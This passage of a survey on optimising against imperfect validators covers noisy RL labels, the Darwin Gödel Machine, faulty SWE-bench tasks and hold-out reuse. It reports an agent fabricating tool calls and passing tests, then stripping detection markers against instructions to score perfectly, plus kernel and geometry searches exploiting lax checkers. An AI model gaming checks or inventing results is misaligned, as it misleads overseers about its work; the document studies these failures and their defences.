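An error in an answer key also persists, and it is worse than a missing test because the right answer gets no reward. Rahman and colleagues replaced a chosen share of correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. They used 2,048 questions for most runs and kept only those that the untrained model had solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts.

With up to 30% of labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph problems, got worse once 50% of labels were wrong.

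When Llama was trained on mathematics, its training reward rose almost identically however many labels were wrong. The model evidently learned the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones, so the reward curve did not show that labels were wrong.

Preparation also mattered here. Rahman and colleagues trained different versions of Llama-3.2-3B with a key in which 70% of the labels were wrong. The version first trained on both mathematical text and written reasoning improved most. Written reasoning alone wasn't enough, although it had produced some improvement under majority voting.

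Claims that a completely wrong answer key does no harm are less well supported. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found correct labels in data that was said to be 100% wrong. After they removed those labels, training on the wrong ones gave results in mathematics 8–10% worse than training on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, real annotation mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

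Rahman's results with 70% wrong labels are still puzzling if we consider each question separately. On a question with a wrong label, right answers never pass and some wrong ones do, so J is negative. According to Rad's equation, the model should then get worse on 70% of its training questions. Either the improvement on test questions comes from something other than the labels, or learning on one question affects the others.

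### Gains from random rewards

The first possibility is a serious one for Qwen models. Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could improve substantially when the rewards were random or incorrect, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) recounts. A random reward has J = 0 and carries no information about which answers are right.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that data contamination makes such results unreliable. If a model saw the test questions before reinforcement learning, training might only help it recall their answers. The paper examines one reward given at random half the time, one given only for incorrect solutions, and one given for a popular wrong answer.

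*Spurious Rewards Paradox* also favours memorisation as the explanation and looks for signs of it in the model's layers. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also count a genuine improvement as a leak, so the tests alone can't show how much of the gain was recall.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) looks instead at clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. It argues that with random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the model's entropy, or how spread out its answers are. The model might then more consistently give an answer it already favoured.

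The paper reports that its training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. This makes memorised training questions a less likely explanation, but the model may still have memorised test questions. Memorisation and greater consistency could also both be involved, since a model that becomes more consistent may settle on an answer it remembers. Testing on questions written after the model's original training would help separate the two explanations.

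Any claim that a Qwen model learned from wrong labels therefore requires a comparison with a run that used random rewards. Only the improvement beyond that run is evidence that the labels helped. Random rewards don't always produce large gains. In Rad's experiment, a Qwen model gained only 0.6 points on Python problems at J = 0, where the reward was unrelated to correctness.

### Why unrelated errors cancel

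The second possibility is that questions affect one another. Reinforcement learning adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) estimates that with 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. In one batch of 256 questions, 76 had a wrong majority label but at least one right answer. By a first-order estimate, the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of those 76.

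The errors matter if they point in similar directions. The sum of 256 errors of equal size is 256 times as long as one error if they all point the same way, but only about 16 times as long if their directions are unrelated, because the length of a sum of unrelated vectors grows with the square root of their number. The useful part of the update grows faster than the square root, because correct labels on different questions partly share a direction.

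Wilson and colleagues measure misdirection, R, as the length of the sideways error divided by the length of the gold update, meaning the update that gold labels would have given. They derive

R² = ε × (sₑ² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions, and ε is the share with wrong labels. For one question, sₑ is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the gold update. The average alignment between questions is ρₑ for the errors and ρ_g for the gold updates. An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical.

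Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, errors and gold updates are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0), R is 0.22 for a batch of 256 and 0.02 for a batch of 25,600. If ρₑ is 0.04, R is 0.45 for the smaller batch and 0.42 for the larger one, so increasing the batch size hardly helps.

Wilson and colleagues compared kinds of error by calculating the updates that different rewards would produce from the same set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base answers. They compared each update with the gold update using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They corrected the estimates for sampling noise, so an estimate can slightly exceed 1.

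| Error rate | Labels flipped at random | Labels flipped by a shared length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 31% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct. At a 20% error rate, flipping labels at random left the direction of the update intact, while the length rule turned it most of the way to a right angle from the gold update. At 31%, the length rule turned it slightly past a right angle.

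When labels are flipped at random at rate ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. This factor equals J when right and wrong answers have the same error rate, so the formula agrees with Rad's result that noise slows learning. If the length rule also flipped equal shares of right and wrong answers, J was still about 0.37 when the update turned away from the gold update. As in the "python" experiment, a positive J does not protect training when the errors follow a pattern that the model can learn.

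Majority-vote errors behaved like the random ones. The corrected cosine between the majority-vote and gold updates was about 1 on all five models tested (0.997 to 1.013). Rewarding answers for length alone gave a cosine of −0.415. An ordinary reward model gave 0.982, which indicates a small but measurable bias.

This is strong evidence about the direction of individual updates, but the main analysis excludes questions whose answers are all wrong, because they have no gold update. Majority voting can still reward a wrong answer to these questions. In one batch, including them kept the corrected cosine at 0.985 but raised the misdirection from 0.43 to 0.75.

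The study by Wilson and colleagues is weaker evidence about full training runs, because they trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and report results only up to step 20. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points from training on gold labels. The accuracy of the vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on gold labels.

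Doubling the batch didn't close that gap, so something other than ordinary averaging error must be causing it. Over the nine steps they tracked, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The collapses Shafayat and colleagues saw came hundreds of steps later.

### Fresh questions or a fixed set

Wilson et al. conclude that label-free training should use fresh, varied questions, because reusing the same ones lets their errors accumulate. But He et al. found that small, fixed sets of questions were safer.

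One group measured cosines, which show whether an update points in a good direction, while the other measured stability, which shows whether a model can go through hundreds of updates without collapsing. A small set of questions may be safe mainly because its updates soon stop. Fresh questions keep producing updates, which helps as long as the errors remain unrelated.

The errors in the labels may not stay unrelated. Once a single answer starts winning the vote on many questions, as 0 did in Rahman's science run, those labels all push the model in the same direction. Fresh questions would then add to the shared error, and a larger batch wouldn't remove it. If so, varied questions help early in training and become a risk later, but nobody has yet measured the errors over the course of a collapse.

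The evidence also conflicts on whether to update the labels during training. Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, labels from the model's current vote delivered 98% of the useful part of the gold update, compared with 63% for labels from the original model. But Shafayat and colleagues found that training was much more stable when the original labels stayed fixed. Keeping labels fixed may therefore make training safer but slower.

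To test this, researchers could give the same model the same number of majority-vote updates on 32 repeated questions, on several thousand repeated questions, and on questions that never repeat. They would measure ρₑ and accuracy on new questions throughout. If ρₑ rises before accuracy falls in the two larger runs, each group's advice is right for a different stage of training. If a run collapses while ρₑ stays near zero, shared errors aren't the cause. Repeating all three runs with fixed labels would show whether the danger comes from the questions or from the model's ability to change its own labels.

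## Agents that rewrite code or run research against a score

When a loop edits a program over many rounds, it accumulates real improvements but also mistakes that happened to score well. If the program is the agent making the edits, a bad change can also make later edits worse.

Coding agents also have easier access to their validator than the language models that evolved Bitcoin trading programs, which worked against a simulator outside the code they were editing. A coding agent often works in the same file system as its tests and logs, so an ordinary edit can change the validator's input.

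### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Nobody can supply such proofs for a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark scores instead. The system is a coding agent made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can edit the program, but the model never changes.

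The first agent could only run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection, and having many working offspring lowers it.
2. The parent analyses its own benchmark logs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
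4. The new agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks.
5. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

The score therefore affects how often an agent reproduces, but a low score doesn't remove the agent. Two ancestors of the best final agent scored below their parents, and a loop that kept only improvements would have deleted both.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems, each with hidden tests, from open-source Python projects. To save money, new agents started with 10 problems and went on to 50 more if they could still edit code. They attempted another 140 only if they solved over 40% of those 60 and ranked in the archive's top two.

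After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of its tasks, while the first solved 20%. Luck can't explain a gain that large. If all 80 new agents had been no better than the first, the best would have scored about 33% on 60 tasks, or about 27% on 200. The edits were also sensible. The agent added a tool to replace a specific piece of text instead of a whole file, and a step that makes several attempts at a problem and has a model choose between them.

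A second experiment, on the Polyglot benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, shows selection on luck more clearly. On the 50 tasks used for selection, the first agent scored 14.0% and the best agent scored 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both on the full benchmark, where the first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The best agent's drop of 7 points is about one standard error for a score on 50 tasks, so it could be chance, but the optimizer's curse also predicts such a drop. The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the best agent's score on the other tasks was probably below 30.7%. Even so, it solved about twice as many problems as the first agent.

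Two control runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so improvements to the agent couldn't lead to better edits. In the other, the system always edited its latest working version instead of choosing from the archive.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on the model or the benchmark:

| Agent and test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
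| Evolved on SWE-bench, same benchmark with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, same benchmark with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The first two rows show that the new tools help other models, but the tools might still suit only SWE-bench, since both rows use that benchmark. The third row is better evidence against this, because the agent evolved on SWE-bench gained almost as much on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The last row is much weaker evidence, because a gain of 4.5 points on 200 tasks is about one standard error. The results therefore support only half of the paper's claim that both transfers reflect general skill.

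The design also assumes that an agent that solves more benchmark problems is better at improving itself. Both are coding tasks, but an agent that fixes bugs well could still be bad at designing agents that do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This measure is closer to the ability to self-improve, but it takes longer to observe because the descendants have to exist first.

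### Invented test results and a disabled detector

The agent sometimes reported work that it hadn't done. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would write a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests of the Django web framework passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run nothing. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by the system's co-developer Sakana AI, the invented log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated its code as having passed.

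Sakana AI lists this among the cases where the system hacked its reward function. That seems too broad. The agent believed the invented log, but the log couldn't raise its SWE-bench score because hidden tests determined the score.

An attempt to stop agents from inventing tool use led to gaming. Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds with a new validator that scored agents from 0 to 2 on whether they avoided such inventions. The agent's program inserted special markers into its records whenever it really used a tool, and the validator counted an invention if the model later typed those markers itself. An agent that avoided this could earn the rest of the score by using tools in every call to the model.

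One agent legitimately scored 1.67, partly by deleting invented tool results from its output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage, because it had stopped inserting the markers despite an instruction to leave them alone. With no markers to imitate, the model produced none for the validator to detect, but the agent continued to invent tool use.

The edit replaced the markers with a format described as structured in a code comment, so the change could look like routine cleanup. The edit doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check, but the effect on the score would have been the same either way. A loop that picked the highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that had made real progress.

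The researchers had already hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that gaming was more frequent when those functions were visible. But the validator also relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit, and hiding the functions didn't protect those markers. People caught the problem because the archive recorded every change, so they could read the edit.

### Faulty tests in the benchmark

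Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered it, and they describe it as a set in which "all tasks are solvable". OpenAI created the set in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem, but reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that many tasks were faulty.

It audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

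- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution needn't have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that never appeared in the problem description.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted faults.

Almost all of these errors are false negatives. A test that no agent can pass lowers every agent's score equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Most of the faulty tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run, whose agents never scored above 50%, were probably of this kind. The audit shows that the benchmark was worse than Zhang and colleagues believed, but the faulty tests don't account for the rise from 20%.

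The same faults matter much more at high scores. If 82 of 500 problems are practically unsolvable, an agent that solves everything else scores 83.6%, and the best models had reached 80.9%. At that level, a loop has little left to gain from ordinary skill and can raise its score much more by guessing what the faulty tests require.

Models can do better than guess if they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. In a further check, GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each reproduced details of some problems or their original fixes. (GPT-5 had the answers in front of it while it asked, so OpenAI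 used another model to check that it hadn't given too much away.)

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. A developer who chose between two strong models by their SWE-bench scores could easily pick the one that had memorized more of the benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less exposed to this problem because its first and last agents used the same fixed model. Better tools might still help that model use what it had memorized, but they can't add to its training data.

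OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on these tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and this review found 200 of them broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks overall are broken.

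A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the lower count, or 105 by the higher, even if it solved every sound one. Some of those passes may be good solutions, but at least part of the score comes from tasks where passing is weak evidence of a correct solution.

In some of the broken tasks, the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review in 4.1%. These are the worst faults for a self-improving loop, because the agent can keep an edit that makes it stop work too early without lowering its score.

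Both audits could easily have missed lenient tests. The first looked only at problems that a model often failed, where tests are more likely to be too strict than too lenient. The second started from a filter that used task descriptions, attempts and records of failures. Such a filter has little evidence for flagging a task that every model passes with a partial solution, so the true share of lenient tests may be higher.

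A separate audit by the company Datacurve found wrong pass or fail verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. That figure isn't far from OpenAI's, though Datacurve had an interest in the result because it published the audit alongside its own rival benchmark.

### Speed-ups and geometry that fooled the checker

Lenient checks do the most damage when the score has no upper limit. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to rewrite kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. The company claimed speed-ups of up to 100 times. Outsiders who tried the code found that some of it was slower than the original.

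The fault was in the evaluation code. All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back* quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, as saying that the team had run its benchmark twice and got very different results, which should have made it stop and think. Sakana AI then acknowledged in a post-mortem that the system had found a way to "cheat" by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation to score well without making the code faster.

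A human engineer who tuned a kernel for a month and measured a 100-fold speedup would probably suspect a timing error. Errors in measured speedups are probably heavy-tailed. Real gains over well-tuned code are mostly modest, but a broken timer or a skipped correctness check can produce an apparent speedup of any size. A search for the fastest kernel therefore tends to select kernels whose scores are wrong.

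Mathematicians have run into a similar problem with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and revise programs that search for mathematical constructions. The validator is a program that checks whether a construction meets the conditions and scores it. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so a checker for a geometry problem might accept two distances as equal if they differ by less than a tiny amount.

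AlphaEvolve exploited that tolerance. The mathematician Terence Tao, one of its users, describes a search for sets of points in which each point has several others at the same distance. The system put many of the points so close together that the checker treated their distances to other points as equal. Suppose the tolerance is one billionth and two points lie a trillionth apart. Their distances to any third point differ by at most a trillionth, so the checker accepts those distances as equal.

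A smaller tolerance only forces the points closer together. Tao and his colleagues closed the loophole by checking with exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic. With interval arithmetic, the checker tracks the smallest and largest value each number could have and accepts a claim only if it holds across the whole range. In some problems, this makes the checker reject valid constructions that it can't verify, but any construction that passes does meet the conditions, however hard the optimiser searches. This works because the conditions can be specified completely, which is true of few targets outside mathematics.

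### Autoresearch and the test on a larger model

Autoresearch, Karpathy's loop of five-minute training runs, had no exact checker, yet its gains survived a slower test. Garry's List notes that the agent may not edit the file that prepares the data. *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, adds that the validation data is always the same part of a large text collection, and that the model never trains on that part.

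In the main run, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), Karpathy ran the search on a 12-layer model, then applied the kept changes to a 24-layer one. This cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) reports the same counts and the same 11% gain.

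Some of the 20 changes were probably luck. Suppose that none of the 700 had any effect, and that the loss varied at random from run to run. The first run would beat the baseline half the time, the second would beat both earlier results a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of "improvements" is then

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

A loop that keeps every new record would therefore keep about six useless changes. The number is probably smaller in practice, because many changes make the model clearly worse and never come close to a record. But 20 is well above six, which suggests that most of the kept changes had a real effect.

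In an earlier run, the agent kept a useless change. It tried 83 changes and kept 15, and by the same calculation about four would be kept by luck. A commenter in simonpure's Hacker News thread noticed that the last of the 15 was a new random seed, the number that sets the random choices at the start of training. Changing it from 42 to 137 lowered the loss without improving anything. According to Karpathy's own report, neither the new seed nor another kept change, a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, helped again in a later session.

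An OpenAI competition to train small models in ten minutes avoids most such cases with a stricter rule. According to the instructions hosted on Mintlify, a new record must beat the old one by a fixed margin, and entrants must submit enough runs to show that chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01). Autoresearch instead uses the time that repeat runs would take to try more ideas. This is reasonable if someone later tests the result, because the only harm from a new random seed is an inflated score.

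Users also worried that hundreds of experiments would overfit the validation data, since each decision uses the same text. The test on the larger model is partial evidence against this. The leaderboard Karpathy used requires a model to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which Mintlify describes as an average of 22 evaluations, and doesn't count validation loss. Changes must also work for models of different depths. If the agent had only fitted the quirks of one piece of text, its changes would be unlikely to help a larger model reach that score sooner.

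The result is for all the changes combined, so it doesn't show which of them helped, and some may have done slight harm. It also isn't clear how many combinations Karpathy tried on the larger model before he reported one. CORE scores are noisy, so trying a few combinations would make a good score by chance more likely.

The five-minute limit is another weakness, because it favours whatever learns fastest at the start. In the 83-change run, the agent's first success was to halve the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update, which allowed more updates in five minutes. A month earlier, the leaderboard had recorded a gain from doubling the batch size for a 26-layer model. Karpathy had made that change after finding that larger models work better with larger batches. A longer search against the five-minute score wouldn't have corrected this bias, because it would have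 tuned the small model more precisely to five minutes of training.

Autoresearch seems to have avoided serious harm for ordinary reasons. A full run of the larger model took about two hours, 24 times as long as one experiment, so a slow check was always practical. Most edits adjusted existing settings modestly, which kept the search close to designs that people already understood. Prediction error on unseen text is also a good measure of a language model at this scale, as long as nobody tampers with it.

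Another commenter in the same thread asked how the agent would compare with standard software for tuning settings, given the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy replied that an agent can rewrite any part of the code and choose each experiment based on the last one, but he agreed that many of its changes were ordinary tuning. He later reported that a second round had cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, partly through new design features, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project. Neither round had a control run with a conventional tuner, so the results don't show whether an agent was needed.

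METR treats results like these as anecdotes and suggests comparing agents with the progress people make in similar public contests. On Karpathy's leaderboard, the record fell from 3.04 hours to 2.76 in the week to 5 February 2026, a 9% gain made without the agent. By that standard, the agent's 11% gain in two days is good, but not far beyond what one expert had been achieving.

### When the output is a research result

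Faster training is easy to recognise, but when a research agent proposes a method meant to work in general, a score on the data used to develop it can't show that it does. Anthropic therefore checked the methods found by its automated alignment researchers, a group of Claude agents working on AI safety problems, on tests the agents hadn't seen. Such a check can expose a method that works only on the original data, but it can't show whether the question was worth asking or whether the experiments answer it.

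Those judgments still need people who know the subject. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Repeating one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

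Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. But a fast validator wouldn't normally measure what the agents failed at. A loop that scored the projects on whether the code ran and the experiments finished would have given both full marks.

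## Testing a validator and limiting how hard it is optimised

A fast score may be a good guide for one task and useless for another, even within the same loop. An engineer can test the score on each task by running the search and putting the candidates it would keep through the slow check.

### Checking the top scorers

Slow checks on a random sample mostly test candidates that the loop will discard. In the earlier example, where one candidate in a hundred exploits a flaw in the validator, slow checks on 50 random candidates would probably miss every exploit. But the top scorer among a thousand candidates is almost certain to be an exploit, so one slow check on it would expose the flaw.

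The correlation between score and target among the top scorers is hard to interpret, since it falls as selection tightens even when the validator is harmless. It is more useful to measure how often top scorers beat the current version, which is what the loop would otherwise keep. If the true rate is p, a rate measured in n checks has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 50 checks and a true pass rate near one half, the standard error of the measured rate is about 7 percentage points. If 25 of the 50 pass, the true rate probably lies between 36% and 64%, and halving that range would take 200 checks. Even 50 passes out of 50 can't rule out a failure rate of 5%.

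This is practical when an expert can judge a candidate in an hour, but much harder when each check requires a year of live trading.

The same checks can show how many candidates a search can safely compare. Suppose the engineer scores 1,000 candidates with the fast validator, splits them at random into 100 groups of ten, and runs the slow check on the top scorer in each group. The average of those 100 results estimates the value that a search of ten candidates yields. If the engineer then merges the groups ten at a time, the top scorer in each larger group has already been checked, so the average of those ten results estimates what a search of 100 yields. In the exploit example, the two averages would be around +0.41 and −1.44. The second average uses only ten results, but a gap that wide would usually be clear.

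A good result applies only to the kind of candidates the engineer tested. The filter described earlier improved a model for five rounds and then began to harm it, although the filter never changed, so the engineer has to repeat the check on new top-scoring candidates as the loop runs. Adjusting the validator until it agrees with the same 50 results doesn't count as a new check, because those results are a small hold-out set and stop being an independent test once the engineer tunes the validator to them.

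### Why a hold-out wears out

A hold-out gives an unbiased estimate of a candidate's performance if the candidate was chosen without using the hold-out. Once the results influence the next candidate, that candidate's score can benefit from chance patterns in the hold-out.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on data in which no attribute could predict the label. They generated 20,000 rows, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss, and set half the rows aside as a hold-out. Their simulated analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier then combined 500 of these attributes. Its true accuracy could only be 50%, but it scored over 63% on both halves.

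A short calculation reproduces that figure. About 503 of the 10,000 attributes pass by chance alone. In the hold-out, each is shifted towards the label by about 0.015 standard deviations, which is too little to matter alone. Over 500 attributes, these shifts add up to 7.6, while the random variation grows only to √500, or 22.4. The classifier's advantage is therefore 0.34 standard deviations, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%. The analyst had used the hold-out only to confirm what the training half suggested, which many people would consider good practice.

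Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable hold-out, called Thresholdout, that answers questions without giving direct access to the data:

1. The analyst, or a search program, asks about a quantity such as a model's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout calculates it on the training data and on the hold-out.
3. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training figure.
4. Otherwise it returns the hold-out figure with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
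5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise ensures that no single row has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This makes the hold-out's chance patterns hard to learn. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points, the threshold. When the researchers made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

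In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hold-out, provided the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. But to guarantee answers within 5 points with 95% confidence, for 1,000 questions and a budget of ten, the paper's formula requires about 69 million rows. About 2,100 rows would have been enough if the analyst had fixed all the questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues used less demanding settings in their experiments and say that the values in the proof aren't intended for direct use. A practical version therefore needs its own testing.

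### The Ladder

Many loops only require checking whether a candidate is the best so far. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a mechanism for this in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

The Ladder compares each submission's error on the hold-out with the best error published so far. If the new error is lower by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. For example, if the margin is 1 point and the best error is 20%, the Ladder reports 20% for a submission with an error of 19.5% and 18% for one with 18.3%. With this margin, the published error can fall only about a hundred times, so entrants learn little about the hold-out however often they submit.

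Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's largest error is at most proportional to (log k / n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n hold-out examples. The worst-case error of the leaderboard then used by Kaggle, a competition platform, grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies Kaggle's worst-case error by ten but raises the upper bound on the Ladder's error by only 26%.

An entrant with several accounts weakens this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A research loop would have the same problem if it gave each of its agents a separate Ladder and let them share results. Using a single Ladder for the whole group avoids this. Even then, a loop gets no credit for a real improvement smaller than the margin unless it combines several of them.

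### How much harm reuse does

Reuse can be fairly harmless in practice. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on submissions from a real Kaggle contest about photo quality. Little overfitting had occurred, and the errors on Kaggle's leaderboard were generally within the range expected from chance. The Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. In a deliberate attack, however, the accuracy of Kaggle's method fell rapidly as submissions increased, while the Ladder had only a small bias.

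One reason may be that Kaggle limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precise the published scores are. Similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred entries may amount to far fewer independent tries. Most entrants are presumably trying to build a better model rather than probe the leaderboard.

The size of the hold-out matters as well. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, with independent errors. The highest-scoring model will appear about 1 point better than it is on 10,000 examples, and 4.5 points better on 500. An error of 4.5 points is too large for a contest in which the leading entries differ by several points, though an error of 1 point is tolerable.

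One contest isn't enough to show how often reuse is safe. Autoresearch is another encouraging case, since its gains carried over to a larger model after hundreds of decisions based on the same text. But a search program can submit far more often than a person, and it could find the same exploits an attacker would.

Thresholdout and the Ladder also address only overfitting to chance patterns in the hold-out data, so neither can expose a flaw in a trading simulator that affects every year of data.

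### Stopping early

Early stopping uses gold labels to detect when a score becomes misleading, so that training can end there. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their correct answers. In majority-vote training, accuracy on these problems and on several separate test sets peaked at nearly the same step. Stopping at the peak on the 174 problems therefore preserved nearly all the improvement on the test sets.

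So few labels were enough because the collapse was steep. With one answer per problem and an accuracy of 40%, the standard error on 174 problems is 3.7 points, so a slow decline of 2 points could go unnoticed. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems makes such a decline somewhat easier to detect. Early stopping also can't make up for what the model failed to learn from the score. Even at its peak, the majority-vote model trained on DAPO fell well short of the gold-label run.

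A KL penalty requires no labels, but one strong enough to prevent collapse may also hold back useful changes. In the earlier example of a model that learned to answer 1 to everything, the gain in reward outweighs the penalty unless the penalty's strength, β, is above 0.043, which is more than 40 times the value Shafayat and colleagues used in the run that collapsed. In the gold-model experiment, the penalty acted much like stopping early. Under heavy-tailed error, it can fail to preserve any gain.

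### Searching less

Searching fewer candidates is the easiest limit to apply. In the exploit example, the winner's expected value peaks at seven candidates. But a cap gives up gains when the validator is good. If there were no exploits and the correlation stayed at 0.5, the winner's expected value would be 0.77 with ten candidates and 1.62 with a thousand.

The cap has to apply to the total number of candidates the loop scores between slow checks. A loop that scores ten candidates a round for a hundred rounds has scored a thousand, and in the exploit example it will almost certainly have adopted an exploit by then.

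Another option is to limit which problems the optimiser works on. When Shafayat and colleagues used majority-vote training on only the easiest third of DAPO, training stayed stable and the results were comparable to those of gold-label training on the whole set.

### Combining validators

Requiring several validators to agree works well if they make different mistakes. Suppose three validators each pass 20% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. If their errors are independent, all three pass only 0.8% of wrong answers, but they also all pass only 73% of right ones. If they all err on the same answers, the combined rates are still 20% and 90%, with three times as much checking.

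Optimisation tends to exploit the errors that validators share, as it did with the three judges in Zhou's arithmetic experiment. Validators that disagree on ordinary answers before optimisation are therefore only weak evidence that the ensemble will stay reliable under it. A more useful test measures how often they accept the same wrong answers from the optimised model.

Another kind of ensemble takes less compute and combines a model's present and past judgments. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to choose the better of two answers without human labels. For each pair, they score a choice of one answer as +1 and the other as −1, average the model's eight current choices, and add the average of the pair's labels from earlier passes. The sign of the total becomes the new label. If the current average is −0.2 and the past average is +0.5, the total is +0.3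 and the earlier preference stands. If the total is zero, the model doesn't train on that pair.

Qwen3-8B trained on these labels averaged 72.2% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 71.7% with plain majority voting and 70.9% before training. Adding a reward for consistent written critiques raised the average to 73.5%. The benefit from past judgments alone was small, perhaps because earlier versions of a model share most of its mistakes.

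### Checking votes with tools

A developer can improve the signal instead of limiting optimisation. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a second language model reads each solution and writes a Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution's vote counts five times.

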